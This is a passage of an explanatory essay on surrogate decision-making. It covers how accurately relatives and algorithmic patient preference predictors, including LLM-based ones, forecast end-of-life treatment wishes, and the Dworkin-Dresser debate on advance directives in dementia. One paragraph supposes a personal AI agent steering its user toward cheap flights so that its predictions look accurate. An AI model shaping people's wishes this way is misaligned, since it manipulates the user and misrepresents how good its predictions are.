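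The Smucker and Ditto papers appear to describe the same 401 pairs, and Fagerlin's 361 elderly pairs may well overlap with them. Three of the best-known findings about surrogates may therefore depend largely on one group of people, so results from other groups deserve some attention.

The evidence is mixed on whether planning or discussion improves surrogates' predictions. Clayton and colleagues list five studies in which one or the other was associated with better predictions. In one, from 1998, surrogates who had talked with the patient in detail about end-of-life care had almost twice the odds of predicting correctly. But families who have these talks may already understand each other better. In a much larger study of 2,750 pairs, discussion was associated with less uncertainty among surrogates, but no type of planning was associated with fewer errors.

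Clayton and colleagues also describe a small experiment in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others heard only a verbal description. All eight who watched the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. With only 14 pairs, the experiment only suggests that some wrong predictions may come from picturing the illness badly rather than misjudging the person.

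*Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Portugal that randomized 58 pairs of palliative care patients and their surrogates. Half discussed the patient's directive with a doctor for 40 to 50 minutes, and the others discussed symptoms. A month later, agreement had risen on eight of the directive's 12 questions in the first group and on three in the second, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Two of the questions had little room for improvement because everyone in the first group already agreed that the patient would want palliative care and effective pain relief, which almost anybody would want.

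The most encouraging recent trial measured agreement on broad goals instead of particular treatments. In *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024) enrolled 426 pairs of patients and surrogates at dialysis clinics. Some clinics offered a structured conversation of about an hour, with an optional shorter one later. Patients and surrogates separately said whether care should aim to delay death or provide comfort, first if a severe complication left recovery unlikely and then if the patient developed advanced dementia. They could also say they weren't sure, but the researchers counted that as disagreement even if both said it.

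Two weeks later, 61% of the pairs in the program agreed in both scenarios, compared with 50% of the others. The advantage is probably real, but it may not come entirely from better predictions. Agreement also rose from 39% to 50% in the group without the program, perhaps because the first round of questions prompted families to talk. The program's conversation also left patients less conflicted about their choices, so some pairs may have come to agree because an unsure patient made up her mind. In addition, 49 of the 231 pairs in the program are missing from the two-week comparison, compared with eight of the 195 others.

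### What hypothetical scenarios can't measure

All these experiments use imagined illnesses, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that this overstates surrogates' accuracy. A daughter at a hospital bedside has to absorb medical facts while frightened and short of sleep. But she can ask the doctors questions, and she has a real prognosis to consider instead of a written description of a stroke.

The standard for scoring predictions is also imperfect, because patients' answers vary. Suppose again that patients with settled preferences give the wrong answer 11% of the time. A surrogate who knew every patient's real preference would still score only 89%. One who scored 68% would be right about the real preference roughly 73% of the time, if her mistakes were independent of the patients' mistakes. This correction is modest, and it would also apply to any rule compared with her.

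*When Life Imitates Art* (2014), from the American Bar Foundation, compares these experiments to *The Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples tried to guess each other's answers. It argues that a preoccupation with matching answers has distracted researchers from how surrogates decide. Some surrogates don't try to predict the patient's choice; of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five said they had decided by the patient's best interests. Counting a mismatch as an error also assumes that the patient wanted an exact match, but many patients would let a relative depart from their stated wishes.

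Still, the law usually requires surrogates to choose as the patient would, and the experiments are the best available evidence on whether they can, though no single accuracy figure applies to every decision. In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) gave 64 Swiss families 24 scenarios that combined eight states of health with three life-threatening complications. Predictions were right about 85% of the time where more than two thirds of patients wanted treatment, 70% where more than two thirds refused it, and 60% where patients were more evenly divided.

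The gap between 85% and 70% suggests a bias toward treatment. When in doubt, most surrogates predicted the patient would want it. A surrogate with this bias will predict well for patients who want everything done and badly for those who don't, whatever her average accuracy.

### Deciding as a family

Frey and colleagues also tested whether several relatives predict better than one. In each family, they picked one person at random to play the patient. The other members predicted that person's answers individually, then discussed each scenario and agreed on a joint prediction. The researchers also calculated what a majority vote would have produced.

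| Who predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surrogate chosen by the patient | 68% |
| Surrogate assigned by law | 70% |
| Family after discussion | 71% |
| Family by majority vote | 72% |
| One family member picked at random | 67% |

The differences are too small to matter much. In 41% of families, the patient's chosen surrogate was also the legal one, which helps explain why letting patients choose made no difference. Combining the views of about three relatives per family didn't add much either. Averaging guesses works best when people make different mistakes, and relatives probably make many of the same ones. Groups may have an advantage in the hardest cases, because only they did better than chance where patients' preferences were divided.

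Ties occurred in 17% of votes. The researchers counted them as refusals because they expected relatives to overestimate how often patients want treatment. Counting them as acceptances would have cut the accuracy of voting by about seven points.

People care about who makes the decision as well as how accurate it is. In a separate study, Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 in retirement homes to imagine being either an incapacitated patient or a relative, and to rank six ways of making the decision. Both samples put a surrogate chosen by the patient first, and a family discussion or vote next. A statistical rule based on similar patients' choices came last. If people care that much about who decides, relatives' 68% accuracy isn't a sufficient reason to replace them, even with a more accurate method. But the respondents weren't told how accurate each method was, and some might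 have ranked them differently if they had known.

### The burden on the surrogate

Most people would choose a relative to decide for them, but making those decisions can distress the relative. *Systematic Review: The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) covered 40 studies with 2,854 surrogates, more than half of them family members. In the studies that measured how many surrogates were affected, at least a third suffered emotionally from making the decisions. Surrogates most often described stress, guilt about their decisions, and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. These feelings typically lasted months and sometimes years. Nine of the studies also reported benefits for a few surrogates, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient.

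Some of this distress would have come anyway, since most of the decisions concerned someone who was dying, and the studies couldn't always separate the burden of deciding from grief. But surrogates often said that knowing which treatment the patient would have wanted made it easier. In the dialysis trial, surrogates who had been through the program were less anxious three months after the patient's death than those who hadn't, although both groups had similar levels of depression and post-traumatic distress.

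A living will might therefore help a family even if it doesn't make their predictions more accurate. The mother's form could help her daughter in this way, but only if the daughter believes it answers the question. If the mother had explained what she meant by "machines", the daughter might still have predicted wrongly about the ventilator, but she would probably have spent less time afterward wondering whether she was wrong.

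## How accurately algorithms predict a person's choices

If relatives predict a patient's choices no better than a simple rule does, a more elaborate rule might help them. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that estimates which treatment a patient would choose. Ten years later they joined Brian Earp and others in proposing a version that would learn from the patient's own emails and medical records.

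### From surveys to a digital twin

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the data that Rid and Wendler wanted for a model that predicts patients' treatment choices. Researchers would survey many people about their age, gender, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various hypothetical illnesses. The model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. Doctors would then enter an incapacitated patient's characteristics and get back a probability, such as a 70% chance that a woman with pneumonia would accept a ventilator.

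Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the result. Doctors and surrogates could simply discuss it. It could also be a weak default, which applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, which applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

Critics replied that even an accurate prediction of this kind fails to respect the patient, because it rests on facts about other people. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares using such a prediction to sentencing an offender according to the reoffending rate for his race. On this view, a doctor should consider what makes this particular patient want or refuse treatment, just as a court should consider what makes this offender likely to reoffend.

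In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by suggesting a predictor that uses the patient's own data. They would take a large language model, already trained on a huge body of general text, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on one person's emails, blog posts, social media activity and health records, perhaps with her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. Doctors would describe her condition to the model and ask what she would want. The model would answer in words and could give reasons.

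As of April 2026, the group had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from other models, some of which resemble the proposal more closely than others.

### Tests on medical choices

The largest medical test so far used ordinary machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of aging would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more about the person's preferences.

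All three models predicted better than the participants' own partners. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the participants, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group. Average accuracy reached 70.6%. Two of the researchers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier published a critique of the personalized predictor.

But *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, an analysis of 1,469 people in the Swiss part of the same survey, found that 65.2% wanted CPR. Always predicting "yes" would therefore be right about 65% of the time, so using data about the individual probably improved the best model's accuracy by only about five percentage points. The samples aren't identical, so this baseline is rough.

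The survey answers may also be a poor target for prediction. Only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside a hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. A model that predicted every answer would reproduce many choices that people might change after a short talk with a doctor.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn a person's priorities from her earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, they used real cancer patients' choices to generate 50 synthetic patients, each of whom chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. With only five, its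 accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. Ten choices raised that to 64%, and further choices added little.

Cheng and colleagues later described this kind of data as homogeneous, meaning that the patients had similar underlying preferences. GPT-4 could therefore have reached 70% by learning what these patients generally wanted. For a follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, they simulated 605 kidney patients whose preferences varied. GPT-4 predicted a patient's choice between two kidneys with 75.5% accuracy after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. Since one choice reveals little about a person, much of that accuracy probably came from questions on which most patients would agree. We can't tell how much, because the abstract gives no score for always predicting the more popular option.

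*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reported a less favorable result when it tested predictions of individual people's moral decisions about allocating kidneys. Showing the language models 20 of a respondent's decisions produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in another that allowed for indecision. The 20 decisions therefore contained enough information to predict the person's later ones, but the language models didn't use it. Newer models may use it, but the result is a good reason to test a simple model alongside any complicated one.

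The highest published figure, 86.7%, comes from a very different kind of study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built ACPAgent, a prototype based on GPT-4o, and asked 15 people in Singapore aged 40 or over to train it as their proxy. Participants told it their preferences, such as how much cost mattered to them, and then went through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life in a divided family. In each, they chose for or against CPR before seeing ACPAgent's suggestion. The software added what they had entered, including any disagreement, to its instructions for the next round.

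The 86.7% figure represents 65 matches out of 75, from 15 people and five scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page for a project to build a personalized predictor, cites it as an early result. But it mostly measures whether a model can apply preferences that someone has just explained to it. A relative who had sat through the same session might have done equally well, and the study had no relatives to compare. The result provides almost no evidence of how well a model would infer an unspoken wish from old emails.

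### Accuracy relative to self-consistency

People don't always repeat their own answers, so some researchers judge a prediction against how well the person agrees with herself. They ask everyone the same questions twice and divide:

relative accuracy = share of answers predicted correctly / share of answers the person repeats

If a model predicts 68% of someone's answers and she repeats 80% of them, its relative accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 85%.

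The best-known study to use this measure is Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), the latest version of which is titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI held two-hour spoken interviews with 1,052 American adults about their childhood, work, family and views on society. Participants also completed surveys and took part in experiments, and repeated the outcome measures two weeks later. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of this material and had it imitate each person. To keep the test fair, they removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with anything the model had seen.

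The table covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures. In the final column, 0% is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and 100% is people's rate of agreement with themselves.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Relative to self-consistency | Share of the gap closed |
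|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 75%, so a relative accuracy of 92% overstates how much the model learned about individuals. The final column is a better measure. The interview and surveys closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own second answer, which is still a good result. Demographics, the main material for the 2014 proposal, closed almost none of it.

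When people's answers contain random errors, a model that knew their real preferences would match their answers more often than they repeat them themselves. With the 11% error rate used earlier, the model would match 89% of answers and self-consistency would be about 80%, so the model's relative accuracy would be 0.89 / 0.80, or 111%.

The measure has already caused confusion. An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues reported a relative accuracy of about 85%. Earp and colleagues describe this correctly at one point in their 2026 paper, but then write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates manage. Marchegiani (2026), who criticizes their proposal in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, also treats the figure as the share of correct predictions. If people repeat about 80% of their own answers, a relative accuracy of 85% means that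 the model predicts about 68% of answers correctly, which is also the average accuracy of relatives in medical studies. The questions are too different for a fair comparison, but the 85% figure gives no reason to think that a model would predict a patient's choices better than a relative would.

### Matching the average and missing the person

The interviews helped much less with behavior than with opinions. Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games of sharing, trust and cooperation for real money. The model's average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, while people's choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players also chose the profitable option more consistently than real people. A travel agent with the same flaw might overestimate how readily the man in Lisbon would give up a night's sleep to save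 $400.

A simulation can also accurately predict how many people in a group will make a choice without predicting which ones. If a model correctly predicts that 60% of patients will refuse a feeding tube, randomly shuffling its predictions among the patients keeps the total at 60% but removes any information about who will refuse. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested for this problem with digital twins, models that each represent one real person using a large amount of data about them.

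Wang and colleagues used digital twins, AI simulations of individual people, to reconstruct 12 behavioral studies. Their main data came from 2,058 Americans who had each given more than 500 responses about their background, personality, thinking and behavior. In earlier tests, the twins had correctly predicted 71.7% of held-out answers, about 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. In the reconstructed studies, the twins could reproduce average human effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer data improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of real people researchers would need to question.

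Many of those experiments had no obvious connection with the information the twins had about the people they modeled, which may explain the weak results. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how Americans think the other political party sees them, where a person's own party should matter a great deal. Even in that study, better models and more information didn't reliably improve the results.

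This fits the results of the economic games. Personal data seem to help most when they are closely related to the question, as when someone's views on religion help predict her views on the family. If that is right, a few dozen answers about illness and treatment would probably improve a medical prediction more than ten years of messages about restaurants. A doctor needs the part of the prediction that is specific to the patient, because she is treating one person rather than a population.

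### Predicting or quoting

Marchegiani argues that a personalized predictor is useless whatever data it has. If the patient's messages contain relevant evidence, her doctors and relatives should read the messages themselves, with their dates and context. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model relies on patterns in its general training data. Its prediction is then the same kind of guess as the 2014 model's, but sounds as if it were based on knowledge of the patient.

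In Marchegiani's example, a car crash leaves a woman called Alice unconscious, brain-damaged and permanently paralyzed. Suppose that a month earlier she had told a close friend in a message that she could think of nothing worse than being paralyzed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A model trained on that message might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the message is better evidence of her wishes than the prediction.

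Suppose Alice had spent years repeating her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin. Recently she admitted to a friend that she had doubts, but she still agreed with her family because she feared their judgment. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably favor the view that appears most often in them, even if she no longer held it.

Marchegiani instead proposes software that would search the patient's messages and show relatives what she wrote, sorted into statements for and against the treatment. Each statement would come with its date, its source and a link to the original. If the search found nothing relevant, the relatives would know that.

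Marchegiani's argument leaves out indirect evidence. In the study by Park and colleagues, nobody could have looked up most of the answers in the interviews, because the researchers had removed overlapping questions. The interviews and surveys still raised accuracy from about 60% to 73%. Many small clues about a person can improve a prediction even when no single quotation settles it. But a family can't check a prediction built from hundreds of clues, so the objection remains strong where relatives need to see the grounds for a decision.

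She is also right that this study doesn't test the 2024 proposal. The model had each person's transcript in its input, whereas a model fine-tuned on somebody's emails would have to rely on what it had retained from training. Even the version that Park and colleagues fine-tuned, which reached 75.2%, was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions and still used each person's interview and survey answers.

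Sorting the quotations a search finds into "for" and "against" is itself a kind of prediction, and it can go wrong. Marchegiani's sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and her remark that her faith matters to her as a sign that she might want it, but neither conclusion follows. Relatives can at least see the quotations and disagree.

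A search can also miss relevant messages. In the MemPABench tests of AI agents, memory systems that searched for relevant text rarely found an applicable preference. A search for a patient's views on life support should have less trouble finding a remark about machines, but it could still miss a message about how peacefully somebody's grandmother died at home. Quoting private messages also exposes more than a prediction does, including what the patient's friends wrote to her and things she may have hidden from her family.

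Combining the two systems seems better than using either alone. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could show a 1990 email in which a man, upset that a friend's father couldn't communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could check that the email exists and discuss whether he meant it, though they still couldn't be sure that it produced the prediction.

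### What the model learns from

Sharadin doubts that a language model is the right tool for predicting a patient's choices. Its basic training is to predict the next piece of text, and a model that is good at predicting one thing may be useless for another. Nobody expects a climate model to predict medical preferences, however much data it has. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change a language model's answer. Developers would also have to decide which emails, posts and platforms to include, and different reasonable choices would produce different predictions for the same patient.

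Earp and colleagues reply that these are problems to investigate by building and testing a predictor, and that human surrogates are sensitive to wording too. This is a fair reply about accuracy, and Park's study shows that models trained to predict the next word can still make useful predictions about people. But a predictor is harder to test on the patients who need it, because they can't say whether it is right. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could compare a prediction made from earlier data with what the person says shortly before losing capacity and, if she recovers, afterward. That would be much better evidence than asking healthy people to imagine being in a coma.

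Medical records can also cause a model to make wrong predictions. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that these records often underdocument the preferences of marginalized patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model trained on those orders couldn't distinguish a Black patient who wants CPR from one who fears that doctors will give up on him too soon. It might recommend CPR for another Black patient who trusts her doctors and would refuse CPR.

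Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that a predictor should look for the treatment most consistent with the patient's deeper values, even when she would have chosen something else. In their example, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse them. That seems sensible, but the accuracy tests all score a model against the answers people actually gave, so a predictor that corrected for fear, or for false beliefs about CPR, would score lower.

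Sharadin's moral objection is that a system can make its predictions more accurate by changing what people want. Video recommendation systems may do this, since some tastes are easier to predict than others. The objection has less force for the use Rid and Wendler first had in mind, because a predictor can't change the wishes of a patient in a coma. It has more force for a personal AI agent, which deals with the same user every day. An agent that always shows the cheapest flights first may eventually lead its user to always book them, which would make its predictions look very accurate.

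### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) argues that using a predictor wouldn't respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy even if the predictor were always right, because autonomy involves more than receiving the "right" treatment. He thinks other benefits could justify such a tool, such as honoring what was distinctive about the patient or making the decision easier for her family. According to Marchegiani, Annoni later added that a preference has to come from the patient through a specific act of self-determination, so an attitude that software detects in her emails doesn't qualify.

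Funer and Hempeler make a similar distinction, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Buchanan and Brock held that signing an advance directive is itself a choice, like signing a contract, and not only evidence of what someone would choose. On this view, even a 99% accurate prediction that the mother would refuse a ventilator doesn't count as her refusing it.

Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy means more than satisfying preferences. They reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that a decision based on a patient's own values respects her autonomy more than one that ignores them. Funer and Hempeler note that both sides rank an explicit directive above a prediction.

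The disagreement therefore matters mainly when there is no usable directive. In that case, the usual alternative to the software is a relative's prediction, which isn't the patient's own act either. If Annoni is right, his argument counts against the standard account of substituted judgment as much as against the software, and he accepts that it should change how we justify both. People could avoid part of the problem by deciding in advance whether they want a predictor used, which would be an act of self-determination even though the prediction itself would not.

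### How accurate it would need to be

In 2024 Earp and colleagues thought that a personalized predictor needed to be only somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful. Critics object that it would cost money, use a lot of private data and require staff training. A group led by Nikola Biller-Andorno argues that anyone who wants to use a predictor to challenge relatives, or to settle a dispute between them, should first show that it clearly outperforms relatives.

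Earp and colleagues now concede that the case is strongest if the predictor is much more accurate than the alternatives. But they think a predictor that was only as accurate as relatives could still help. For example, it might have information about a patient from the last few weeks, when her daughter hadn't spoken to her. Some patients also have no relatives or friends to decide for them, and any personal evidence would be better than a stranger's guess. These patients are probably the best case for an early trial, because nobody who knows them would have to compete with the software.

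Even an accurate predictor could harm families. Relatives might find it hard to resist an answer that comes with a number, or feel they have to prove the software wrong. Earp and colleagues would let families decline to use the predictor unless the patient had wanted it, and would leave people responsible for the decision. They also hope that disagreeing with the prediction would prompt relatives to notice when they are following their own wishes instead of the patient's. Relatives could plausibly react either way, and only trials with real families could show which reaction is more common.

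### Helping people write directives instead

Funer and Hempeler think developers should put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes as into building predictors, which they don't oppose. Software could explain treatments in simpler language, show how an illness might progress, and point out contradictions in a draft. For example, it could have asked the woman with pneumonia whether her refusal of machines covered a few days on a ventilator for an infection. Heidi Mertes, one of the critics they cite, calls the personalized predictor a detour because it takes so much effort to guess what an earlier conversation could have established.

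Earp and colleagues reply that people have promoted directives for decades with limited success, citing Morrison, Meier and Arnold's critique of advance care planning. That critique is a good reason not to rely on directives alone, but a weaker reason to doubt better software. Many of the old forms failed because they were vague and lacked explanations, and a program that asks follow-up questions might prevent those problems.

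Prediction and written directives are also moving closer together. NUS Medicine now describes its predictor as a "patient co-pilot" that identifies a person's priorities by taking her through scenarios. It then shows which of her values led to each suggestion and where those values conflict. She has to take part while she still has the capacity to make decisions. The session could produce both a written directive for the situations she has considered and a prediction for unforeseen ones.

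Some bioethicists have proposed that a predictor fill in a directive for the person to approve or edit. Funer and Hempeler mention another tool that tells users what percentage of people like them would choose CPR. Both could help someone who doesn't know where to start, but the trials of pre-marked forms suggest a serious risk, because many patients kept whichever goal was already marked. A predicted answer would also be a default, and a more persuasive one if people believed it was based on knowledge of them. Many would accept it, which would make the predictor appear to have been right. It would be safer for people to answer first and see the prediction afterward, as the participants who trained ACPAgent did.

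## Whether earlier or present wishes should govern

Sometimes a surrogate knows both what a patient used to want and what she wants now, and the two conflict. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins, 2014) describes an imaginary woman, Rupina, who writes a directive refusing treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she develops Alzheimer's disease. She does develop it, and in the middle stage she is happy most of the time, still cares about many things, and tells her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

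Hawkins points out that Rupina is luckier than many people with Alzheimer's, who are often frightened or anxious. Philosophers write about patients like her because treating them clearly both benefits them and goes against their earlier wishes.

### Wrong estimates and real conflicts

Many apparent conflicts between earlier and present wishes come from a mistake about one of them. A surrogate may read a form too broadly. Dresser (2018) warns in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that the patient may also have overestimated how bad life with dementia would be. A patient who refused treatment because she expected only misery might have written a different directive if she had been better informed.

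Hawkins rules out these mistakes in Rupina's case. Rupina knew that dementia progresses slowly, that refusing treatment might shorten her life substantially, and that some patients are content, but she didn't want her life to end with a demented phase. Her caregivers know that she now fears death. Since nobody has misjudged either wish, somebody has to decide which counts for more.

*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* defends directives on related grounds: people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and someone may rank her lifelong values above her later enjoyment, however great. This is a good defense of a well-informed directive like Rupina's, but a weaker defense of one that depends on a factual mistake.

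*Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* argues that dementia transforms how a person thinks, and that the preferences she forms as a result are legitimate and deserve weight. It adds that clinicians already tend to give these preferences weight, whereas philosophers have mostly favored the directive. But brain damage can change preferences without the person learning anything from experience, so the argument needs a way to distinguish which changes deserve respect.

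The daughter's problem is still one of estimation, because her mother has expressed no wish since the stroke that could conflict with her form.

### Dworkin's case for the earlier wish

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the directive should govern. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he begins by asking why we let people make choices that are bad for them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If so, a directive about dementia deserves little deference, because its author has never had dementia. But Dworkin points out that we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking.

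He concludes that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Someone with mild dementia can still do this if her choices are reasonably stable, but someone with serious dementia can't, so her present choices lack the authority of an able adult's. Her earlier decision about dementia keeps its authority because it was about the kind of life she wanted to have led.

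Dworkin argues that an earlier decision can outrank a present desire. He considers a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood. If the man later begs for a transfusion while he is still able to decide, doctors should give it. But suppose the accident that made the transfusion necessary also left him temporarily deranged, and he begs for it in that state. He will recover, and he will be appalled if he has received blood. Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy, even though he wants it at the time.

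Perhaps we would refuse the man blood because he would later regret it, more than because he has lost capacity. Dworkin replies that we would give blood to a Witness who still had capacity and begged for it, even if we were sure he would regret it the next day. This shows that future regret alone doesn't justify refusal, but not that lost capacity alone does, because the deranged Witness has lost capacity and will also regret the transfusion. Rupina will never recover and regret her antibiotics, so the example supports following a directive during a temporary loss of capacity better than it supports following hers.

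Dworkin accepted that, on his view, if a patient with serious dementia pleads for treatment that he once refused, respecting his autonomy means denying it. Dworkin wrote that we might still treat the patient because denying treatment would be inhumane, but that we would be violating his autonomy.

Dworkin also limited the argument to decisions that people have actually made. In 1980 a Massachusetts court allowed the family of Earle Spring, who was 78, conscious and senile, to stop the dialysis keeping him alive. According to Dworkin, the family argued that Spring had loved physical activity when he was well, and so would not have wanted to go on living. Dworkin thought this kind of inference might help to show what was good for Spring, but that it wasn't a decision by Spring. Most people with dementia have never made such a decision, so Dworkin's argument for the earlier self doesn't apply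 to them.

In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin added an argument about welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding boredom, from critical interests in having the things one values come about. For example, if a sailor wants his wooden boat preserved, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought that Rupina would likewise still have an interest in avoiding a demented final phase after she had forgotten her wish to avoid it, and that this interest would matter more than her enjoyment of the garden. On this view, letting her die would be good for her as well as respectful.

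Hawkins rejects this argument about welfare. Having the right to make a decision doesn't make the decision good for you, since someone can achieve exactly what she valued and be no better off by her own standards. Preserving the boat also does the dead sailor no harm, whereas Rupina would know that she was dangerously ill and would be frightened.

Hawkins concludes that antibiotics are best for Rupina but takes no position on whether doctors should give them, because respect for the directive might still outweigh her welfare. If Hawkins is right, defenders of the directive have to argue that doctors should follow it even though doing so would harm her.

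### Dresser's case for the present

In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), law professor Dresser argued that the law was too concerned with who patients used to be. People often revise their ideas of a life worth living when they become ill, and while they have capacity, they can change their decisions to match. A patient with dementia may change just as much but can no longer update her instructions, so following them may sacrifice her present interests to values she no longer holds. Dresser would instead have surrogates consider the benefits and burdens of treatment as the patient experiences them now.

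Dresser's view doesn't always favor treatment. Someone who once asked for every possible treatment may now find it painful and frightening, and Dresser would let a surrogate stop it. New Jersey's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Conroy*, saying that doctors should keep treating a patient in severe pain if she had earlier asked to be kept alive regardless of pain.

Dresser also criticizes the Spring decision, but for neglecting Spring's present interests. He was otherwise in good physical health and could have lived for five more years on dialysis. According to press reports, he had told nurses that he wanted to live. But he sometimes physically resisted dialysis, and staff had to sedate him heavily. His resistance may have meant that he wanted to die, or only that he wanted the needle removed, so a surrogate who considers only the present still has to estimate what the patient wants.

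Dresser's general argument is that today's decision can only affect the patient's present and future, so satisfying her past interests is pointless. Dworkin replies that people care about things beyond their own experiences, and some of these can still come about after the person stops caring. For example, a lifelong Jehovah's Witness with dementia may forget her faith. If only her present interests count, doctors should give her blood, but many people would feel that this wronged her.

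Dresser's practical proposals are more moderate than her theory might suggest. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, claims only that doctors should *sometimes* disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and participate in their lives. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, a working paper for the US President's Council on Bioethics, considers what families should be free to refuse when there is no clear directive:

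- Refusing oral antibiotics for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships would be outside the limits.
- Refusing major surgery or chemotherapy for someone with moderate dementia is a much closer case, because she may not understand or remember why she is in discomfort.
- Refusing tube feeding for a barely conscious patient is often defended as reasonable, because it is doubtful that she benefits.

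These judgments depend on how burdensome the treatment is and how much the patient has to lose. Rupina's antibiotics are an easy case by both measures.

### How much ability a present wish requires

Dworkin held that a person's present wishes could override her earlier ones only if she was still able to act on her convictions. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes his claim that people with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy. She separates having values from working out how to act on them. A woman with Alzheimer's may still think it important to help others but be too confused to find a way to do it, and her surrogate can work that out for her.

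Suppose a woman with Alzheimer's once valued independence above everything, and so refused in advance any life-prolonging treatment if she developed the disease. She no longer cares about independence but is still devoted to her family. On Jaworska's view, her surrogate should follow her present values, which give her a strong interest in living.

Jaworska's position seems better suited to the middle stages of dementia than Dworkin's. We don't usually think that people's values lose authority because they need help acting on them. But values can be hard to distinguish from habits. If the woman gets upset when nobody lets her set the table, she may want to be useful, or she may just like the routine. Hawkins finds Jaworska's objection to Dworkin convincing, but notes that it leaves two sets of values in conflict, and someone could still argue that the older set matters more.

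According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a central point of autonomy is to let people control their experiences through their own choices. So on this view, a patient who can still choose has a claim to have her choices protected, even if they don't express any settled values. Dworkin's defenders can reply that choosing tea over juice is far less morally important than living by one's convictions.

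The deranged Jehovah's Witness is a harder test for Shiffrin's view, because he also exercises his will when he begs for blood. Shiffrin was writing about permanent dementia, though, so she could perhaps treat him differently. He will soon be able to decide for himself again, whereas Rupina's future choices will all be of the kind she makes now.

### Whether the patient is still the same person

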